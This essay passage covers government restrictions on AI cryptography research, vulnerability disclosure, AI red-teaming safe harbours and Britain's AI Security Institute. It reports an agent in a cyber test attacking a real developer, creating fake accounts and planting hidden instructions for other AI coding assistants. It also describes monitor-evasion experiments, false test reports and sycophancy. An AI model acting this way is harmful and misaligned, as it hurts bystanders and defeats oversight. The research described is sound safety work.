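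A Reuters report the next day, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), was more definite. Two anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google paused in November, they said, and one of the sources said Anthropic had paused as early as October. According to VandeHei's account, it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. Its denial was general and does not rule out a pause in one field, so the reports remain credible, though nobody has confirmed them on the record.

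The agency may want more than a pause. Reuters' sources described draft rules that would require people in the AI industry to have American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The NSA would see important findings first, and companies would limit what their customers could do with the models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work because it had been classified.

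### Caution about publishing and caution about research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordination between the companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The reported request does not make this distinction. If a discovery threatens a system in use, defenders may need time before the details are published. But Goldwasser opposes slowing research because cryptography owes its strength to open scrutiny and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

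The joint statement cites this argument with approval, which is awkward if both companies had already stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a different position on a podcast the following day. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

The best argument for pausing research is that spies cannot steal results that do not exist, whereas delaying publication does not prevent theft from a company's own computers. The best argument against a pause is that others may find the same results. Two companies reached theirs separately, and the British precedent suggests that even a well-kept mathematical secret may last only a few years. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security researcher, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources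 said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, the pause has used up most of the lead.

A long pause would also hamper defence. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that fewer people looking for weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, and those standards need the scrutiny that Clipper lacked. A short pause while the companies tighten their security is easier to justify than rules with no end date.

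### Who can be asked to stop

In 1977, researchers at several universities had the relevant knowledge of cryptography, and it was also in published papers. The work required little equipment, and any graduate student with access to a library could continue it. In 2026, the most advanced results come from unreleased models that belong to a few companies and run on enormous numbers of chips. Outside cryptographers can still work by hand or with weaker models, but they cannot reproduce the companies' results. The draft restrictions could also end academics' use of commercial AI tools for encryption research, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026).

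This makes a request much easier to enforce. Inman had to persuade a profession that valued publication, and one uncooperative author or a leaked manuscript could defeat him. The NSA now needs the agreement of three companies, which can stop a line of research among their whole staff and block it for millions of customers. The companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the agency, which VandeHei says already scrutinizes unreleased models and occasionally delays them. In securitization theory's terms, Inman's audience was spread across universities and Congress and only partly accepted the threat, while the audience that mattered in 2026 was a few executives, who could accept it before the public knew about the issue.

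Democracy Now! reports that the NSA's authority to impose restrictions is unclear. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography, and clearances normally apply to people doing government work. The 2009 executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, which does not obviously include a company's own discovery. A contract with the NSA could allow the government to classify such a discovery, as Adleman feared in 1980. The Invention Secrecy Act applies only if somebody files for a patent.

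If the government ordered scientists not to publish, the First Amendment objections of 1978 would still apply. But if a company agrees to a government request, there is no dispute for a court to decide, and a professor who loses access to a model generally has no constitutional claim against the company. She might argue that officials coerced the company, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that they may not pressure private parties into suppressing speech on their behalf. To win, she would have to prove what the agency and the company said to each other, and much of that may be secret.

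The threat had really increased, which explains much of the NSA's behaviour in 2026. The companies had found actual weaknesses, and restricting the details would have been sensible under any framing. The threat explains the proposed clearances less well, since they would exclude a trusted foreign cryptographer even from helping to fix the weaknesses. It also does not explain why the agency relied on private requests, which meant it never had to defend the policy in public the way Inman did.

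## Outside researchers and the disclosure of software flaws

Outsiders who look for flaws in ordinary software have fared better than foreign cryptographers would under the NSA's reported draft rules. In 2003 American prosecutors admitted they had wrongly convicted a man for telling a company's customers about a flaw, and by 2016 the Pentagon was paying outsiders to hack its websites. Officials described hacking as a threat to national security throughout those years, so a security framing does not always exclude outsiders.

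### How disclosure works

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets somebody do something its designers meant to prevent. Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a mistake in a free program that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. To check that a connection was still open, a computer could send the server a short message, state its length and ask for it back. The program did not compare the stated length with the real one until the fix added that check. Before then, someone who sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back the letter and whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include other people's passwords.

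Specialists call the usual way of handling such a discovery *coordinated disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it, and the two agree on a deadline, often 90 days. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a correction (a patch) and sends it to users. The finder then publishes the details so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the flaw affects many companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass information between them.

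The deadline is a compromise. Some researchers used to publish flaws at once, which forced companies to act but also helped attackers. Others told only the company, which often did nothing. A deadline gives the company time to write a patch but keeps it from suppressing the report. Users remain at risk until they install the patch, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repaired.

### From lawsuits to invitations

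Two American laws made this work risky. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits access to a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, which include software. Both laws allow lawsuits as well as criminal charges.

In 2001 a music industry group threatened Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, over a paper on defeating its copy protection. His team withdrew the paper from one conference, went to court, and presented it at another conference four months after the withdrawal. Bret McDanel was wrongly convicted for emailing his former employer's customers about a flaw in its messaging service. Prosecutors argued that revealing the flaw had damaged the system. They abandoned that argument on appeal, after he had served a 16-month sentence. In 2008 Boston's transit authority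 obtained a court order that stopped three MIT students from giving a conference talk on weaknesses in its fare cards. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

Security agencies had little to do with these cases. The complainants mostly wanted to protect their revenue and reputations, so this early hostility is weak evidence about the effects of security framing.

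Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Federal Register (2015) lists the requests for an exemption covering research on software flaws. Academic researchers wanted it to cover all software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked about vehicles, and a coalition of patients and researchers asked about implants such as pacemakers. Carmakers, the tractor company John Deere and trade groups for software and medical devices objected that the findings would help criminals. They also wanted any exemption to include a disclosure rule giving manufacturers time to fix flaws. The federal agencies responsible for transport, the environment and medical devices had strong reservations about safety. Another agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA),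 supported a broad exemption and thought other laws could deal with the risks.

The supporters could point to a recent example from July 2015, when two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. That October the Librarian allowed good-faith security research on consumer devices, land vehicles and medical implants that no patient would use, but not on systems such as nuclear power plants. Researchers had to work in a controlled setting and use their findings mainly to improve security or safety. The exemption contained no express rule on disclosure because opinions were too divided. The exemption was delayed by a year, except for voting machines, to give other agencies time to respond. EFF called the delay "not only pointless, but actively counterproductive".

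Researchers also had to obey every other law, including the computer-crime act. According to TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, officials kept this condition when they later extended the exemption to many more devices. They dropped it in 2021 but warned that the exemption was no defence under other laws.

The Pentagon's invitation came from the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Department of Defense. They copied the *bug bounty*, a reward that companies such as Facebook already paid to people who reported flaws. Hack the Pentagon ran from April to May 2016 on five public websites. The department counted 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, the first after 13 minutes. Of these reports, 138 described real and distinct flaws that earlier tests had missed. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of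 Defense Websites*, the programme cost 150,000 dollars, or less than 1,100 dollars per flaw, and about half of the total went to rewards. The department estimated that a comparable audit by a contractor would have cost more than a million dollars.

The invitation excluded the department's critical networks, and a private firm checked participants' backgrounds. HackerOne, the company that ran the programme, reassured hackers who suspected the Pentagon of building a database of them. In November 2016 the department published a standing policy that let anyone lawfully report flaws in its public websites.

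In May 2022, after years of lobbying by security researchers, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the computer-crime act. The policy's definition of such research closely follows the 2015 copyright exemption and excludes anyone who finds flaws in order to extort money. Prosecutors also may not charge someone solely for breaking a website's terms of service. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects parts of the policy with *Van Buren v. United States*, the 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the act.

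As JD Supra points out, the policy does not affect civil lawsuits, so a company can still sue. It does not bind state prosecutors either, and a later attorney general could withdraw it.

Outsiders gained this role partly because nobody could keep them away from the software. A researcher can buy a phone or a car and take it apart at home, and so can a criminal or a foreign spy. Punishing honest researchers would mainly have reduced the number of flaws that manufacturers heard about. Companies had also found that bounties were cheap. These practical reasons probably mattered more than any change in how officials described the threat.

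### When the government finds the flaw

Governments look for flaws too, and their spies can use an unpatched one to enter a target's computers. The US government uses the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. The government first published the process's charter in November 2017. By then, according to The Washington Times (2017), it had lost control of classified hacking tools that others went on to use in large attacks.

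An agency that finds a software flaw submits it to a review board. Threatpost lists the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury, Justice, Defense and Commerce among the members. The NSA, which has an interest in keeping flaws secret, runs the secretariat. Software companies and independent researchers have no seats on the board.

The board applies four criteria, and the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government [Charter]* puts the most weight on protecting the public's computers. The others are the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations; the effect on American companies; and the effect on relations with other countries. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) reports that if the board votes for disclosure, the maker should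 hear about the flaw within seven business days when possible.

The NSA's handling of one Windows flaw shows how keeping a flaw secret can lead to harm. The agency had built a tool called EternalBlue, which used the flaw to enter computers over a network. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used the tool for more than five years and gained much intelligence from it. After learning that somebody had stolen the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and displayed a ransom demand. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts.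 An independent researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the damage by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

The NSA's secrecy was only one cause, since many organizations had not installed a Microsoft patch that had been available for 59 days. But an earlier warning would have given them years to protect themselves. Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, said in SiliconANGLE (2017) that the government must guard flaws "as carefully as our military services protect the traditional weapons", but the theft showed that it had not always done so.

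Somebody else may find the same flaw independently. In 2017 the RAND Corporation estimated from a collection of about 200 exploits that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of secret flaws each year. A Harvard group using other data put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. If the rate stayed constant, outsiders would find a quarter of the flaws within five years by RAND's estimate, and more than half by the Harvard group's lower figure. AI systems that search code quickly have probably raised the rate since then, which weakens the case for keeping flaws secret.

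The public can't easily check how the board weighs these risks. The charter requires annual reports, but the first public count appeared only in 2025. It showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it withheld. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an analyst's objection that "this is policy not law", so any administration can change it. A May 2017 Senate bill to put the process into law did not pass.

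Since September 2021, China has required companies that make or supply network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a patch exists, and they may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free program, to its American maintainers. This was correct under coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

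China's disclosure rules may help officials organize defence. They also give the state a supply of unpatched flaws, and in 2022 Microsoft said that state-backed Chinese hackers were probably using these flaws. In the United States, the government generally has to choose between using and disclosing a flaw only when it finds or buys one. Chinese researchers may still look for flaws, but they have much less control over who learns of them.

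### Carrying the model over to AI

AI researchers have tried to copy these protections, but few can buy a frontier model and examine it at home. Companies run most of these models on their own servers and can close a researcher's account at any time.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers. The companies' terms prohibited much of what a tester does, such as getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and their legal protections mostly covered conventional security flaws. Researchers had lost accounts most often at Midjourney, but also at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The evidence on how many people this deterred is weaker, because it came from informal discussions among colleagues and left out anyone too worried to start testing.

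Longpre and his co-authors asked companies for two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it promises not to penalize their accounts, and to let them appeal if it does. Neither would protect researchers from criminal charges.

Criminals might pose as researchers. The legal commitment largely avoids this problem because a court can examine afterwards whether someone followed the rules. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder because a company must decide quickly whether to block suspicious requests. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers, though they acknowledge that companies could choose partners who do not criticize them. Outside vetting would reduce favouritism by the companies, but people without the right connections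 might still be left out.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a follow-up proposal for a standard flaw-reporting form, the same protections for researchers, and a coordination centre that would track known flaws and what developers did about them. The centre would be useful because systems trained on similar data often share flaws, which Ruth Appel, one of the proposal's lead authors, called "transferable".

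The US government has been slower to act. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused an exemption for research on AI "trustworthiness", which includes bias and other flaws outside security. NTIA had supported the research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the refusal as partly good news because the Office had concluded that section 1201 does not cover common methods such as writing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or opening a new account after a ban. But a company can still sue under the computer-crime act. The Justice Department's 2022 policy may not protect researchers either. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

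State laws have not added protection. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten frontier AI bills from seven states, including four bills that had become law. None restricts researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for those who use AI models in authorized security tests. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protections, worries that companies with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks will refuse more requests from honest testers. That effect is an inference, and companies were already refusing such requests. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack does exclude access that the system's owner has authorized.

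Companies have done somewhat more. OpenAI widened its legal protection to include academic safety research after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support researchers whom others sue, but HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. In its terms, Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company. The federal government has also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. According to Faegre Drinker, it uses CERT's existing reporting platform.

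### Flaws with no patch

These measures suit flaws that resemble Heartbleed, but misalignment often doesn't. Suppose a researcher finds that an AI programming assistant falsely reports having tested its code in 3 of 100 trials. The model has no single faulty line to correct. The company can retrain it, but this may only make the behaviour rarer in the situations the researcher described. If the true rate fell from 3 to 1 per cent, testers would need nearly 800 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A 90-day deadline could pass without anyone knowing whether the company had fixed the problem.

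In March, OpenAI (2026) set up a bounty for safety flaws that shows how far the practice of disclosing software flaws can be extended to AI. It covers attacks that hijack an AI agent through hidden instructions, but only if they work at least half the time. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by agents, which could include some misalignment, if the researcher shows that the harm is plausible and material. For flaws outside its listed categories, the company may pay if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Slight dishonesty by an assistant across many situations would probably not qualify under that rule.

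Coordinated disclosure has nevertheless worked for flaws without a complete fix. In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of weaknesses in how processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. Hardware and software companies had been preparing in secret for about seven months. Their patches blocked some attacks but slowed some computers, and researchers kept finding new variants. Companies can also partly address misalignment by monitoring a model, restricting its tasks or withdrawing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users excessively.

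Delaying publication is harder to justify for misalignment than for software flaws. A delay protects users from thieves who might exploit an unpatched server, but people whose AI assistant invents test results are better off knowing immediately. Some details are still worth withholding, because a prompt that reliably makes a model misbehave can also help an attacker, and a developer might train its next model on published test questions, which would inflate its scores. Researchers could publish how often the behaviour occurs and keep some of the test questions private.

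Alignment researchers may also need to see more than a bounty hunter does. A model's written reasoning can help show whether the model made a false report by mistake or to deceive, but OpenAI's bounty programme treats output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning as a flaw to report. An outsider can find misaligned behaviour through an ordinary account, but often can't explain it without the company's help.

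## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the technology ministry, examines unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. Government testers can get help from AI companies that most outside researchers lack. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and removed some subjects from its remit, but the minister responsible insisted that its work would not change. AISI has since published enough for outsiders to check much of that claim.

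### The announcement in Munich

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress "was surprising even to them". He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, its remit was to "explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

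Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. AISI would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other parts of his department were handling. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle also stressed AISI's ties to the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

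The institute's remit still included misalignment, though none of Kyle's examples involved it. Near the end of the letter, he cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Kyle described the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes him promising a "renewed focus" on security and also saying that the work "won't change". In his statement to Parliament, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he leaned towards continuity, saying that the new name better described "the priorities they have always focussed on".

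Diplomacy probably influenced the timing. Three days before Kyle's speech, US Vice-President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's message was similar to Vance's. Many American Republicans regarded work on bias and misinformation as a cover for censorship. This would explain why a British minister publicly said the institute would not work on freedom of speech, although it had hardly studied the subject before. But Labour also had domestic reasons to sound enthusiastic about AI, since it had published a plan to use AI for economic growth a month earlier. Kyle gave a third reason, a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security.

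### The research agenda after the change

According to The Independent, the old remit already included crime and security. It also covered AI's wider effects on society, the risk of systems becoming autonomous, and whether safety measures worked. In May 2025, three months after the renaming, AISI published a new agenda that covers most of the same topics.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk. Three are the security subjects that Kyle had emphasized: cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "dual-use science". The other three are autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Societal resilience, added in 2025, covers overreliance on AI, job losses that threaten the economy, and harm to health from unreliable answers. The human influence team studies emotional attachment to chatbots and subtle manipulation for commercial as well as political ends.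 An institute concerned only with espionage and crime would have little reason to study most of these topics.

The agenda also assigns separate teams to deal with misaligned systems. The *control* team assumes that a model may be misaligned and looks for ways to stop it from doing harm, for example by having another model monitor its work. To test these methods, AISI built imitations of the code and infrastructure inside AI companies. Researchers give a model an ordinary programming task and a secret one, such as sabotaging safety research, and measure how often the monitor detects work on the secret task.

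The *alignment* team, whose work is far removed from policing, wants to prevent models from attempting harm in the first place, and began with honesty. One of its methods is debate, in which AI systems argue over a question that is too hard for the human judge to answer alone. The team hopes that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. But a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to find the flaw, a problem the team is trying to solve. It also looks for proofs that a system will be honest once its training has fully run its course, and for experiments to show whether real training ever gets that far.

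The agenda is less open about other subjects. It names dual-use science without describing the work, and says AISI cannot publish "the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. AISI would have good reason to keep weapons-related methods private whether it was named for safety or security, but withholding some objectives is a greater obstacle for outsiders who want to know which risks it studies.

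### Counting what AISI published

The AI Security Institute's blog index, which covers February 2024 to October 2026, lists 25 posts from before the renaming and 72 from after it. Many posts lack the institute's subject labels, so the counts below are based on titles and summaries.

| Main subject | February 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, control and oversight | 1 | 17 |
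| Cyberattack and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Effects on users and society | 2 | 8 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 2 |
| Everything else, such as testing methods, safeguards and partnerships | 21 | 33 |

Another reader might classify a few posts differently, but the share of work on misalignment rose from 4 to 24 per cent, which is too large an increase to depend on those choices. The early figures understate specialized work because AISI was small and often covered several subjects in one post. In May 2024, for example, it reported on cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities together. The blog also doesn't show how much AISI spends, and it leaves out anything AISI tells ministers in private.

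All nine cyber posts appeared after 19 February 2026, more than a year after the renaming. If the new name had pushed AISI towards cyber security, some should have appeared sooner. The growing threat explains the timing better, because models were by then improving quickly at cyber tasks. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and it reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

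None of the 97 titles and summaries mentions bias, before or after the change. AISI had discussed racial bias in image generators in early 2024, but bias was never a large part of its work. Kyle's claim of continuity is thus mostly accurate about the research but misleading about the remit, because the government withdrew a public commitment to study social harms such as bias.

Some of the later work fits a security remit poorly. In December 2025 *Science* published a study by AISI and university researchers on how chatbots change people's political opinions. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and a well-chosen instruction up to 27 per cent, while tailoring the message to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended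 to make them less accurate. A hostile state could use these results for propaganda, so one can call the study security research. It is harder to apply that description to AISI's 2026 work on why chatbots flatter their users, or to its pilot study of AI and office productivity.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest contribution to alignment research outside government is the Alignment Project, a grant fund it launched in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had 27 million pounds, including 5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Each project can receive up to a million pounds. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, so the average grant was about 450,000 pounds. The fund's partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Microsoft and Amazon Web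 Services.

The topics extend well beyond computer security and include complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to solve), game theory, cognitive science and methods for examining the inside of a model. As in AISI's own programme, the aim is to bring in specialists who have not worked on AI before.

Among AISI's activities, the fund is the strongest evidence against the view that a security framing closes research to outsiders. AISI did not require British security clearances, which would have excluded most foreign academics. A separate weakness is that companies help pay for research that may find fault with their products. About a fifth of the fund's money comes from OpenAI, and other sponsors also sell AI systems. AISI's role in running the fund reduces this problem but does not remove it.

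AISI was interested in alignment before it was renamed. In August 2024 it announced research on how to argue that an advanced system is safe, with a focus on loss of control. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had helped invent the debate method, also joined before the renaming. The new name did not prevent AISI from setting up the fund, which it might also have set up under the old name.

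### The incident of July 2026

AISI's most detailed public work on misalignment came from a cyber test that went wrong. In such a test, an AI agent has to break into a computer system built for the purpose. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents instead acted against real people and organizations on the internet, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2026). AISI had run the challenge 122 times. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that agents took 19 such actions across ten runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

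In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker corrupts software to reach the people who use it. The model chose a small open-source project with no connection to the test and sent the person who maintains it a harmful change disguised as a contribution. It then created fake accounts to press for approval and planted hidden instructions meant to mislead other people's AI coding assistants.

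The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute then searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. AISI also began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

A test of misuse had turned into a case of misalignment, since nobody had asked the model to attack a stranger.

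### How AISI investigated the model

On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on why the model had behaved this way. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", meaning a fictional character in the exercise. The report examines whether this was an honest mistake.

An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks its software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 sent the harmful change and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task in a simulation with no internet access, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.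 They ran the task 225 times per model, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. Yet when it went on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, which implied that it should not attack. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would hurt someone, though less consistently.

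The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that the maintainer was fictional. The most common one, which appeared in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, was based on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project. This was cited as evidence that the maintainer was an AI planted by the testers, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. There were no bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, though mere confusion should have produced some. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

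To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The figures below show the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
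| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so they may be better behaved or only better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful in a real network, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5's score of zero is not fully reassuring either, because the model mostly gave practical obstacles, rather than the harm it would do, as its reason for stopping.

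Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in a case involving real people. They also want researchers with access to training details to investigate whether training encourages this kind of reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may also let an attack pass if the reasoning describes the target as fictional, and Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed a similar case.

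AISI had an interest in drawing attention to the model's faults, because its own network controls had allowed the agents to reach strangers. But the researchers acknowledge that alignment was only part of the problem and that safer test environments are essential. AISI also gave the records to METR, an independent evaluation organization, whose review will be a better check than AISI's own assurance.

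Few outsiders could have done this study. The researchers read the models' complete written reasoning, which companies normally hide, and ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic shared its findings with them, and both sides agreed to let only a few people at each see the unredacted records. AISI had this access because it tests models for dangerous cyber abilities. In this case, security work gave the institute both a problem to study and the means to study it, and the institute published the results in considerable detail.

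### Critics and defenders

The first critics of the renaming focused mainly on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's remit. He pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The Dutch tax authority, using software that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that decisions about the data used to train AI would be left to the largest internet companies.

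The government replied that work on bias belonged elsewhere in Kyle's department. That division could be sensible, since finding bias in a benefits system requires different skills from testing whether a model can write malware. But one of the programmes Kyle named, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, had started in 2023 with no more than 400,000 pounds to award, so Birtwistle had reason to doubt that anyone would take over the work. His criticism does not apply to alignment research, which has grown since then.

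AISI tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, before it took on its new name and security remit, although defenders of the remit credit the remit for such access. Ministers have also emphasized this access. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. But a security remit does not guarantee access. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not receive the companies' next models. The American government had reportedly asked for the delay.

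The argument about staff and political support is somewhat stronger. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100. A Conservative prime minister founded the institute, and it has kept its standing under two Labour prime ministers. The security framing may have made that easier, because few politicians want to be blamed for weakening the country's defences. It may also have helped in dealings with Washington, where the Trump administration renamed its own institute four months after Kyle's speech. But AISI was already growing quickly before 2025, and interest in AI was rising everywhere, so nobody can say how much of its later growth came from the new name.

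AISI's leadership shows its closer ties with the intelligence community. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the institute. Bigo's account of securitization suggests looking for changes in routine after such an appointment. During Beaumont's tenure, AISI still released its software for control experiments, reported on misalignment in Claude models and published the persuasion study. But routines the public can't see, such as what staff may discuss with outside colleagues, could have changed.

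Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting access to AISI. In a letter to its director on 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until the week of the letter. One slow reply is weak evidence of secrecy, and AISI was dealing with the July incident for part of that time. Still, a body that briefs prime ministers and allied governments should be able to find time for a parliamentary committee.

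### The letter of November 2026

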